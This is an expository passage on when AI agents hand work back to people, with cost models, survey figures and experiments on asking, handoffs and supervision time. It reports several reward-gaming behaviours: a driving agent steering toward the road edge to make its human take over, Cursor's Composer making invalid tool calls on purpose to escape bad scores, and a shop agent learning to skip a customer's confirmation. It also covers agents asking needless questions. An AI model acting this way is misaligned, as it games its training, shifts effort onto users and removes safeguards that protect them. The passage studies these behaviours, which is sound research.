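An agent can also get a person to do work without asking. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), an agent learned to drive a simulated car while a person sat at a steering wheel, ready to take over. The method, HACO, is older than today's language-model agents, but it shows the incentive to lean on people in a simple form.

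HACO gives the agent no reward for reaching its destination. The agent instead learns to drive well from the person. Whenever the person takes over, training raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the action the agent had chosen. An action's estimated value also rises if it leads to high-value situations.

When the car is close to the edge of the road, an agent that steers back has to go on driving with its own limited skill. If it steers towards the edge instead, the person takes the wheel and drives well for a while, which can raise the estimated value of steering towards the edge. The estimates measure how well the car does with a person ready to take over, so an agent can raise them by making the person drive.

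To prevent this, Li and colleagues charge the agent at the start of each takeover. If aₙ is the agent's chosen action and aₕ the person's, both written as vectors, the charge is

1 − (aₙ · aₕ) / (‖aₙ‖ ‖aₕ‖).

The penalty is 0 when the two actions point in the same direction and 2 when they are opposite. On new roads with no human driver, agents trained with this penalty reached their destination 83% of the time. An agent trained without the penalty never reached its destination. It drove straight for the edge of the road, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had learned to make the human drive.

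A flat penalty of 1 per takeover also failed. When Li and colleagues used it in place of the formula, the agent learned to stay parked at the start. People react slowly, so a takeover often begins just after the mistake, when the agent may already be correcting it. The flat penalty then punishes the correction as heavily as the mistake. The agent can avoid the penalty by staying parked, much as an agent penalized for asking questions can avoid the penalty by never asking any.

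Li and colleagues ran each of these variations once, with one person, and reported the agents' success when driving alone, but not how many takeovers each variation caused. The set-up also exaggerates the incentive to rely on people, because the agent had no reward for finishing the drive. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests has a reason to write working code. It could still exploit a user by handing in a half-finished change if it were rewarded for the version the user eventually completed.

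### A habit that spread

Training an agent to ask for information when it needs it can also lead it to ask when it doesn't. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from the training of Beam, a language model with about 500 billion parameters. Reflection first trained a separate teacher model in good conduct for Beam to learn from later. In some of the teacher's tasks, simulated customers left out necessary information at the start, and the teacher had to ask for it. Afterwards, the teacher began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in other kinds of conversation.

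Reflection responded by adding two graders to the reward for helpfulness. One lowers the reward for unnecessary content, including follow-up questions. The other lowers it for withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection weighted each complaint by how often human labellers agreed with it. The graders reduced follow-up questions, though the report doesn't give figures.

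Free help is only part of the explanation. The customer tasks rewarded the agent for asking questions because it needed the answers, and it then kept asking in conversations where it didn't need them. Sun and colleagues' agent learned when to ask. By the end of training, it asked questions in every vague coding session but still seldom asked when the instructions were precise. Their training included both kinds of instruction, which may have helped.

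### When a bonus for asking does nothing

If agents readily adjusted their requests to any change in the reward, rewarding them for asking should make them ask more. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All* with an agent that makes bookings for simulated customers. The customers speak clearly, but a faulty channel replaces each sentence of their replies with "inaudible" 40% of the time. The customers don't know which sentences got through.

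Bao and colleagues took an agent they had trained with a clear channel and trained three versions of it for 40 more steps. One earned a bonus of 0.1 for any attempt to recover missing information, such as asking for it. Another earned the bonus only if it recovered something the channel had removed. The third, the control, earned no bonus. On 100 new tasks, neither bonus changed the success rate by more than 1.8 points, which was within the margin of error. The agents with a bonus tried to recover information no more often than the control.

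The bonuses affected too few of the comparisons used in training. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so a bonus has no effect if every attempt earns it or none does. The broad bonus added a distinct signal in only 6.6% of these groups, and the narrow one in only 1.9%. More than a third of the broad bonuses also went to routine questions near the start of the conversation, which the agent would have asked anyway.

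Reflection gives an approximate formula for how quickly this kind of training changes a behaviour:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π).

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). g measures how much better those attempts score than the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour with no advantage in reward stays at its original frequency. Given the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in 2% of attempts changes about 13 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. Reflection fitted the constant on one run, then used a related formula to predict how much different parts of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

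The failed bonuses are therefore weak evidence that agents won't learn to lean on people. They show that a small, rarely decisive bonus doesn't teach an agent to ask. Sun and colleagues used penalties up to five times as large, on a model that already asked questions in half of its vague coding sessions.

Another of Bao and colleagues' results is a better counterexample. They trained agents to handle shop orders with a reward that checks only whether the final database is correct, so asking the customer to confirm an order was neither penalized nor rewarded. When the channel lost the customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with a clear channel, the agent went ahead 78% of the time. The lack of a penalty for asking doesn't make an agent seek more help when it can earn the same reward without it. Here, the agent learned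 to rely on people less by skipping a confirmation step that protects them.

Training with the faulty channel instead increased the customers' workload. Even when Bao and colleagues later gave these agents a clear channel, customers spoke an average of 28.7 sentences per conversation, compared with 19.1 with agents trained on a clear channel. The number of customer turns didn't rise, so a count of questions or turns would not have shown this increase of about 50% in how much customers had to say.

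Asking more often doesn't always help. When Bao and colleagues told agents to ask customers to repeat themselves if a reply might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after a sentence of the reply was lost, but their success hardly changed. Some training schemes have to guard against agents asking too little. The reward in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), for example, includes a condition to stop agents from avoiding questions altogether.

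### Who has tested the agent's own costs?

The evidence so far comes from settings where human help is free to the agent. Testing whether a cost penalty makes agents rely on people more would require raising only the agent's own costs and measuring how much work it hands to people. No published experiment seems to have done this, though several come close.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ESearch-R1*, trained a simulated household robot to find objects from ambiguous instructions, such as a request for "the cup" in a kitchen with several cups. Moving costs 1 per unit of distance. The first question costs 0.5 and each further question 0.1 more than the last, while consulting the robot's memory costs 0.01. The robot needs to ask questions in these tasks, since removing that option cut its success rate from 61.5% to 10.5%. *ESearch-R1* also varied the costs of moving and asking separately,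 which is close to the experiment needed to answer this section's question, but it reports success and total cost at each setting, not the number of questions. The robot may ask more when moving costs more, but the published results don't show whether it does.

*FrogNano* covers the other half. Its penalty keeps token use down, but the paper doesn't measure requests to people.

The closest case from a commercial product is Cursor's Composer. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that it habitually asked questions to avoid risky edits. However, this habit didn't come from a penalty for using compute, and Cursor had no parallel version trained under a different reward. Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without involving anyone. Training originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely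 to fail. A penalty may therefore lead an agent to exploit some other loophole before it shifts work onto people.

A theoretical result supports the prediction that agents will ask people for help more often when the agents' own time is more valuable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates the best policy for an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or ask a busy person. The more useful work the agent has to do elsewhere, the more it gives up by searching. When the agent could search repeatedly, adding one unit of other work increased the number of answers the person gave under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings examined. These extra questions are efficient, because the policy minimizes total cost. A rise in handoffs after a cost penalty is introduced therefore wouldn't by itself prove that an agent is shifting costs onto people.

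### A two-by-two experiment

A controlled test would train four versions of the same agent, using the same starting model, tasks and simulated user. Two would be penalized for the resources they use themselves, and two wouldn't. Within each pair, one version would be penalized for the time and effort it takes from people.

The worked example from the previous section shows what to expect. Let q be the price of human effort in the reward, where 0 makes it free and 1 charges its full cost. The agent's gain from a handoff becomes

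V(pH − pS) + w(cS − cH) − q·h.

The table applies this to three kinds of step, using the earlier figures. A positive number means that training encourages the handoff.

| Step | No charges | Agent's costs only | Human effort only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes of human work; the agent is 95% reliable, the person 90% | −$0.25 | +$0.13 | −$2.25 | −$1.87 |
| Three minutes of human work; the agent is 80% reliable, the person 90% | +$0.50 | +$0.88 | −$1.50 | −$1.12 |
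| Ten seconds of human work; both are equally reliable | $0 | +$0.38 | −$0.11 | +$0.27 |

The last column gives the joint gain, which shows which handoffs are worthwhile. In the top row, the agent gains from a wasteful handoff only if training penalizes the agent's own costs and nothing else. If agents make more of these handoffs under that penalty than with no penalties, that would be the clearest sign that the penalty itself shifts work onto people. In the middle row, free help is enough to cause the problem, and the penalty on the agent's costs makes it worse. The bottom row shows the danger of penalizing only human effort, as UserVille does. The agent loses a small amount of reward for asking a quick question, even though asking would save money overall.

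The simulated user would need to be able to do real work, such as running commands and fetching files. Bao and colleagues deliberately chose shop tasks that the customer can't complete for the agent. This suits their purpose but rules out most of the behaviour at issue here. The tasks should also include steps that only the user can do, such as entering a password. If the agent stops asking the user to do those steps, the penalty for using human effort is too high.

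Some versions might never try handing work over, which would leave training with nothing to reinforce. Reflection had a similar problem because its model rarely declined questions it couldn't answer. It first trained the model on examples of declining, then used rewards to teach it when to decline. The same approach would work here if all four versions received the same examples of handoffs.

The experiment should also vary the strength of the penalty on the agent's own costs. In the top row of the table, the incentive changes direction at a weight of about 0.66, so an experiment that tried only a weight of 0.5 would find nothing, and people might wrongly conclude that cost penalties in general are harmless. Each version needs several training runs. In Bao and colleagues' study, success rates differed by up to 6.1 percentage points across three runs with identical settings, about as much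 as the fall in low-effort sessions that Sun and colleagues found on the coding task. Although these are different measures, a change of that size in a single run is weak evidence.

Researchers should judge all four versions by the same joint cost, regardless of how each was penalized during training, and record the user's total time as well as the number of requests. They could also test each agent without the user, as Li and colleagues did, to see whether it can still do the steps it used to hand over. A final trial should involve real people, since tests with simulated users in UserVille did little to predict the high-effort questions that programmers later received.

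## What do deployed agents hand back to people, and what does it cost?

Deployed agents sometimes hand back work that they could do themselves. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers building on GPT-6.2 models, includes a prompt to prevent this. Under the prompt, a model about to end its turn with a plan, a suggested next step, a request for a routine decision or instructions for the user to carry out should instead take the steps itself, if authorized, and flag any assumptions. It should stop only if the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user has a decision to resolve, or the next action would be destructive or irreversible.

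OpenAI wrote its example prompts for behaviour it had seen in these models, so such handoffs occur. It doesn't say how often, and it doesn't connect them with a cost penalty. It says that GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable of the two models, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Some of those pauses are probably appropriate deferral. OpenAI also advises raising the reasoning effort to help the model persist through the final checks on long tasks. That advice fits the prediction that a penalty on reasoning favours handoffs most at low effort, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a model with less room to reason loses track of what remains to be done.

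Developers can also add a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. This reduces the agent's idle time, but the question still interrupts the user.

### How coding products treat handoffs

OpenAI's earlier prompt for Codex, its coding agent, covers smaller chores. The model must not tell users to save or copy a file, since they share a machine with it, and it should run a terminal command itself when a simple request, such as asking for the time, needs one. OpenAI tuned the prompt on internal evaluations of correctness, tool use and "bias for action", among other things. It recommends even more autonomy for developers who run evaluations, but says more clarification may be desirable in actual use. Like training without a responder, tuning a prompt on evaluations where nobody answers the model's questions may discourage useful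 questions along with avoidable ones.

Other companies have made different choices. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, an article on the blog of the software firm nilenso, compares the standing instructions of four coding agents. It covers versions from the time of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

| Product | Instructions on asking or carrying on |
|---|---|
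| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Keep going until the task is finished, and try to resolve obstacles before returning to the user |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Use a dedicated tool to ask about preferences, unclear instructions and choices |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | In interactive mode, confirm before going well beyond the request; in non-interactive mode, avoid asking for more information |
| Cursor CLI (Cursor) | State assumptions and continue, without stopping for approval unless blocked |

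These instructions differ mainly on asking the user questions, and barely cover manual steps. Claude Code's question tool is for asking about preferences and choices that often only the user knows, so an agent that uses it a lot isn't necessarily pushing its own work onto the user. Codex interrupts less, but if it makes a wrong assumption, the user has to find and undo the result.

The comparison is one writer's reading of the prompts and did not measure how the agents behave. nilenso acknowledges that the effects of prompts are hard to separate from those of training. For example, the instructions for GPT-5.2-Codex dropped the sections on autonomy and were half as long as those for GPT-5.2. nilenso infers from this that OpenAI had trained the model to persist. If so, readers could learn little about the model's handoffs from its prompt.

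Most evidence that agents ask users to do manual steps comes from practitioners. *You Do It*, an entry in an online collection of habits for working with agents, describes agents that ask users to restart a service or test a program's interface, and users who comply without wondering whether the agent could have done it. In the entry's one example, an agent asked its user to install an app on a phone. The user told the agent to do it, and the agent found a way to do so over a wireless connection. The same reply could be used to test whether other requests are avoidable.

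That request was avoidable, but it may not have been cost shifting. Picking up the phone takes about a minute, while the agent may have used a lot of computing to find its method. By the tenth installation, the agent would clearly be the more efficient choice. *You Do It* attributes such requests to a habit of handing off tasks that seem to belong to the user, which doesn't require any penalty on the agent's costs. The example is an anecdote, and the entry doesn't record how often agents fail when users push back.

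*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so a novice may have to give more instructions to get the same amount done. These findings don't show who typed the commands or how many of the agent's requests were avoidable.

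### What does waiting cost?

An agent can take up a user's time without asking for anything, simply by being slow. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* estimates the full cost of a task as

C = A + wN/(3600r),

where A is the provider's charge for running the model, N is the number of tokens the model generates, and r is the number it generates per second. The hourly price of the user's time, w, is $33.54, the average US wage across all occupations. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

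The average cost per task for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, rose from $1.24 to $4.62. The $3.38 increase corresponds to about six minutes of waiting. The average covers only the programming tasks, out of a sample of 44, that the model solved at every effort setting, so it describes fairly easy work.

The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the model generates text. If the user lost only a tenth of that time, waiting would cost $0.34 and the total would be $1.58. Waiting would still cost more than the model if the user lost over 37% of the time. The formula leaves out queues, the time the model takes to read its input and the time its tools take to run, which makes the estimate too low. A programmer's time is also worth more than the average wage. At $60 an hour, the same six minutes would bring the total to about $7.29.

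Counting waiting time can change which option looks cheaper. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* also examined a strategy of trying each task at the lowest effort setting and repeating it at the highest only if the first attempt fails a check. On a set of command-line tasks, this strategy raised the provider's charges for GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper model, by 8.2% compared with always using the highest setting, but it saved 5.1% when waiting time was included. The calculation assumes that a reliable check already exists. If a person has to inspect the first attempt, the total should include that person's time too.

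The formula counts only the time a person spends waiting for the model to write, so it would miss any work the agent gave them. If an agent stopped early and asked the user to run a four-minute test, the formula would count the shorter wait but not the four minutes.

### Why isn't a success rate the share of labour saved?

If an agent completes 80% of a company's cases, it is tempting to conclude that the company needs 80% less human labour. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, explains why this doesn't follow. The setting is corporate review, such as the security and contract checks a company makes before buying software. With an agent in place, the human hours required are

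L = λ[q·hE + (1 − q)·hR + hW] + B.

Here λ is the number of cases, and q is the share that the agent passes to people, who spend hE hours on each. Checking a case that the agent handled takes hR hours, and hW is the average time per case that people spend on additional corrections. B is the time they spend on upkeep, such as revising the agent's rules. A success rate helps estimate q, but the total time depends just as much on the other terms.

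Suppose a company's staff spend 100 hours a month on 100 reviews, and an agent now passes 20 of them back. These are the hard ones, which used to take two hours each. They now take three, because a person first has to work out what the agent has already done. The staff therefore still spend 60 hours on reviews, so 20% of the cases take 60% of the original labour. Those two percentages come from Canale's example, and the other figures in the table are made up to complete the account.

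| Work | Hours before the agent | Hours with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hard reviews | 40 | 60 |
| 80 ordinary reviews | 60 | 13, for ten-minute checks |
| Repairing five errors that the checks miss | 0 | 10 |
| Upkeep | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 93 |

The agent finishes 80% of the reviews but saves 7% of the labour. If each check took 15 minutes instead of 10, the agent would save no labour.

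The result depends heavily on which cases come back. Canale shows that the share of the original labour contained in those cases is

q + Cov(T, e(T))/h₀,

where T is how long a case used to take, h₀ is the average of T, and e(T) is the probability that a case of that length goes to a person. The covariance is positive when longer cases are more likely to come back, which means people keep a larger share of the labour than of the cases. It can also be negative. If an agent hands back a fifth of its steps, and these are logins that take a quarter of the average time, people keep only 5% of the original labour. In that case, the success rate understates the saving.

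Upkeep matters most when there are few cases. In another of Canale's invented examples, a team reviews five projects a month at 24 hours each, or 120 hours in total. With an agent that needs 66 hours of upkeep a month, the total rises to 174 hours. At 95 projects a month, the agent saves 7% of the team's hours with the same upkeep.

Canale also modelled a company with the equivalent of 140 full-time reviewers and held the share of cases passed to people at about 23%. The company needed from 44 to 169 reviewers, depending on how long exceptions, checks, corrections and upkeep took. The inputs are assumptions, so the range isn't a staffing forecast, but it shows that a company can't tell from the share of cases its agent completes whether it will need more or less labour.

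A success rate also depends on how much work counts as one success. In tests on 300 invented projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, passed 95% of individual reviews but passed every review in only 77% of projects. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the figures were 74% and 25%. Someone has to find the failed reviews, and the tests didn't measure how long that takes.

### How much time do people spend supervising?

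The most detailed public estimate comes from *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on computers. Hinds and colleagues call the work of making AI usable "botsitting", which includes supplying context, checking output and fixing mistakes. Respondents reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on it, or 37% of their time with AI. Another 36% went to using AI to produce work, and the rest to learning the tools and building agents.

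| Activity | Hours a week | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | The AI lacks information or can't find it |
| Supervising output | 2.2 | The output might be wrong |
| Debugging | 1.7 | The output is wrong |
| Cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | Bad output, or tools that don't share information |

On this reading, bad output directly causes at most 1.9 of the 6.4 hours. It also causes some of the supervision, since people would check less if errors were rarer. Supplying context is closer to the agent handing work back to the person, and whether it is avoidable depends on what the agent can access. More than half of respondents said that their AI systems couldn't reach critical information that the respondents needed for their jobs. An agent that asks for a document it has no permission to open is deferring appropriately, even if the company could end such requests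 by granting access once. A worker who pastes the same background into a third tool is doing extra work because the tools are poorly arranged, and this can happen without any agent gaining from it.

Time spent supervising AI isn't necessarily wasted. Workers who said AI improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time supervising it ("botsitting"), compared with 33% for those who benefited least. The first group may simply have been more careful.

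The survey relies on respondents' memory, and it covers AI tools in general, so its results aren't specific to agents. Its sample has a higher share of AI users and technology workers than the working population. Its publisher, Glean, sells workplace AI and has an interest in finding that better-connected tools would solve the problem. Respondents estimated that automation saves them about 11 hours a week, and Hinds and colleagues argue that botsitting, or supervising the AI, takes up much of that time. Their argument fails if respondents had already subtracted the time they spend supervising, because the 11 hours would then be a net gain.

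Company records can avoid some of these problems. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the workforce of the company that makes Claude, where agents are unusually common. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

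The estimates vary widely by department. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a blog post about the report, lists 12 hours of reading a week for marketing and communications, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research. At the assumed 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, 424 hours corresponds to about 8.5 million tokens. A week has 168 hours, so the engineers must leave most of this text unread. The figures describe how much there is to read, and people could spend far less time reading it.

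Anthropic's agents also spend most of their time waiting for human input, which takes up 80% of elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a *Fortune* article on the report. The estimate of waiting costs assumes the opposite, that a person sits idle while the model works.

The 48 minutes don't measure human effort, though, because the person may be in a meeting, asleep or answering another agent. An idle agent costs little, and Hochstein notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For someone running several agents, the interruptions are likely a bigger burden than the idle time. One engineer quoted in the report complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. Besides answering a trivial request, the engineer has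 to stop and read it to find out that it could have waited.

Employees have responded by using more of their Claude sessions to manage agents, which the report calls "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, though this doesn't measure its share of working time. Some of this effort should reduce later supervision, as when employees build an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Software engineers also submitted five times as many code changes as six months earlier, so supervision per unit of work may have fallen.

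### Work that lands on other people

Bad output from an agent can create work for people who didn't choose to use it. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated material that passes for good work but does little to advance the task. The recipient may have to decipher it, correct it or start again. Hinds and colleagues illustrate the problem with a junior engineer who submits a thousand lines of AI-written code at 11 p.m. The code breaks the build, and a senior engineer spends half the next morning untangling it.

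Unlike a handoff, this example involved no request to the senior engineer. A request goes to a known person, who can refuse it or tell the agent to do the step. Bad output is presented as finished work, and the recipient may not know that an agent produced it. Measures that reduce one kind of burden can increase the other. If an agent is told to make assumptions and continue, its user answers fewer questions, but a colleague may have to deal with a wrong assumption weeks later. An agent that skips its own tests to save computation causes the same kind of problem without sending anyone a message.

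It is hard to say how common this is. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 69% of AI users admitted to at least one behaviour that the report groups under careless use of AI, but some of these behaviours, such as using unapproved tools or blaming AI for one's own mistakes, needn't create work for anyone else. The more relevant findings are that 41% of workers sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and 12% pass on output they believe is wrong.

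Respondents reported spending only 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, a week on cleaning up and switching between tools combined. This may mean that the burden on colleagues is small on average, or that people who repair AI-written work often count it as ordinary correction or don't realize that AI wrote it. An average would also hide a burden that falls on a few people, such as the senior engineers who review everyone's code.

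Open-source maintainers are especially exposed to this extra work. They look after software that anyone can use, often as volunteers, and review changes that strangers submit. Suppose an agent writes a change in ten minutes for $2, and a maintainer needs half an hour to review it. If one submission in five is good enough to accept, maintainers spend two and a half hours on review for each change they accept. The submitter sees only whether the change was accepted, and the agent's recorded cost is $2 either way.

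Canale's account would include the maintainer's hours, because moving work to someone outside the team doesn't remove it. Few organizations can record those hours. The company that runs the agent may never learn what happened to the submission, and the submitter's employer has no record of the time the maintainer spent on it. The survey of 6,000 workers would also miss most of this time, since its questions were about AI in people's jobs.

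## When should an agent ask a person?

An agent has good reason to ask a person who has information, authority or access that it lacks, or when asking would take less effort from the two of them combined. Even then, the agent has to judge whether the answer is worth an interruption and how long to look for it before asking.

### Grounds for a handoff

Many tasks depend on a preference that the user never stated. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that repairs a program without realizing that the repair must also work with older versions. Better reasoning won't reliably reveal such facts, but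 they are sometimes written down. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* points out that a project's tests or its record of past problems may already show how a program should behave. An agent can avoid some questions by reading these first.

An agent can also have the tools for a step without having the authority to take it. In the shop tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent can cancel, change, return or exchange a customer's order, but its instructions require it to list the details and get an explicit "yes" first. Confirming takes the customer a few seconds and leaves the decision with the person who is paying.

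Access may be physical or legal. For example, only someone in the building can press a router's reset button, and an agent that prepares a tax return may have every figure it needs but no right to sign the form.

Finally, a person may be the cheaper source of information. Suppose an agent needs the name of the caterer from an office party three years ago. Searching old email would cost $1.50 in computing, while the organizer remembers the name and can type it in ten seconds, worth about 17 cents at $60 an hour. The agent could avoid asking, but asking is still the better choice. If the message also broke the organizer's concentration for five minutes, worth another $5, the agent should search instead.

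### Steps that only the customer can take

Barres and colleagues built a test in which an agent legitimately needs the user to do some steps by hand. The agent works for a phone company and helps a simulated customer whose service has failed. It can look up the customer's account and change some settings, such as enabling roaming. The customer has 30 tools for reading and changing the state of a simulated phone.

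In one task, a customer reports that their phone has had no service for hours. The agent finds the account and asks the customer to check the phone's status. Airplane mode is on, so the agent asks the customer to turn it off, but the signal doesn't return. The agent then asks about the SIM card, the chip that identifies the phone to the network. The phone doesn't recognize the card, and service returns once the customer takes it out and puts it back. The agent made four requests about the phone, all for steps it couldn't do itself.

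Agents did worse when they had to guide a customer through the task than when they operated the simulated phone themselves. Success rates were 18 percentage points lower for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for its o4-mini. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' public ranking, the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, is now 99.1%.

That score depends only on whether the phone works at the end. An agent that makes the customer restart the phone five times before checking for airplane mode can score as well as one that checks that first. The wasted steps are also harder on some people than others. One simulated customer is a retired librarian who worries that restarting the phone will delete precious photos.

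Whether an agent needs the customer's help with a step depends partly on what tools the company has built. An agent with remote access to the phone's settings could check many of them without asking the customer, though some customers would reasonably refuse that access. Someone with the phone in hand would still have to reseat the SIM card.

### Is the answer worth the interruption?

A person's help is not always worth the interruption. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), set out a way to weigh one against the other. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

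The value of each option depends on whether the user wants an appointment. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected value is p for acting, 0.8 + 0.1p for asking and 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below about 0.22, act when p is above about 0.89, and ask when p is in between.

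Asking is less valuable when the user is busy. If both values in the "Ask" row fall by 0.2, asking is best only when p is between about 0.44 and 0.67. If they fall by more than 0.3, asking is never best. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is also worse when the user is concentrating, so the program should be more certain before acting.

LookOut also waited longer to make an offer when a user opened a longer message, because users preferred a longer pause. When it couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it could show the user the whole week instead of guessing a date.

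An agent today usually knows which task the user wants done but may lack a detail. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extend the calculation to this case. The value of a question is

(expected value of the agent's best choice after the answer) − (expected value of its best choice now).

An agent should ask the user a question if the expected benefit of having the answer exceeds the burden of giving it. Suppose an agent booking a flight to London thinks there is a 60% chance that the user prefers to leave in the morning. The right flight is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 4. Booking the morning flight now has an expected value of 7.6, while booking after an answer has a value of 10, so the answer is worth 2.4. If past bookings make the agent 95% sure, the answer is worth only 0.3. The answer is also worth little when mistakes do little harm. If the user can change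 flights for free, so that the wrong flight is still worth 9.5, the answer is worth 0.2 at 60% confidence.

Dong and colleagues tested this rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did poorly when the penalty for asking was very high. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do no worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated what it would learn. The rule also applies the same penalty to every question, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge simplifies mental effort.

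### How quickly does an answer lose its value?

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks whose instructions lacked a piece of information and supplied it partway through. They measured the timing as a percentage of the actions the same model needed with full instructions. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for one set of tool-use tasks. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to deliver, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

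| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value by the 30% mark, presumably because the agent was already building the wrong thing. Information about inputs lost value more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some of the data by exploring. The groups were small, so differences of a few points mean little. Late information can still help. On code repair tasks, supplying a missing constraint at the 90% mark raised the success measure from 0.56 to 0.68.

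In another 300 sessions, agents could decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically around halfway, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. For a missing goal, these averages are well past the point where an answer helps most. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Search first or ask first?

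If the answer might be in the agent's own records, searching them first could spare the person an interruption, but a failed search delays the question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this choice. In its main example, an agent choosing a supplier for a manager doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may appear in earlier orders.

In each time period, the agent can search the records for the answer, do a part of the task that doesn't need it, or wait. It can also send a question to the manager, who is available in any period with probability a. The agent can keep working or searching while the question is pending, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

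Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The numerator is the probability that the answer is in the records, k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, whether or not the answer is there.

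With p = 0.3 and α = 0.8, the first search succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. It fails with probability 0.76, which is 0.70 for the case where the records don't contain the answer plus 0.06 for the case where they do but the search misses it. After one failure, the probability that the records contain the answer drops from 0.30 to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.079, so a second search succeeds with probability 0.063. After two failures, a third search succeeds with probability only 0.013.

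The model has four costs:

- Each period of delay costs w, which is higher for urgent tasks.
- Each search costs c, for computing and tools.
- Each question sent costs κ, for interrupting the person.
- Each answer costs η, for the person's time.

If the agent withdraws a question before the person answers, it incurs κ but not η. Both costs represent human effort, so an agent penalized only for its searches would ignore them and ask about everything.

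Suppose the agent has finished all its other work, its question is pending and the person is unavailable this period. A successful search would save the cost of the answer, η, and an average wait of 1/a periods. Another search is therefore worthwhile if

q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

With η = 0.5, w = 1 and a person available a quarter of the time, the bracket equals 4.5. Together with the probabilities above, this gives an expected saving of 1.08 for the first search, 0.28 for the second and 0.06 for the third. If a search must save at least 0.1 to be worthwhile, the agent should stop after two failures. If it must save at least 1.5, the agent shouldn't search at all.

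The burden of an interruption also affects when the agent should ask. In one of the paper's examples, with p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the agent should ask at once if κ is at most 1.5, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after three failed searches if κ is 8.

### Why other work can justify asking sooner

An agent with other work to do may do better to ask a person than to search for the answer itself, because it can continue that work while it waits for a reply.

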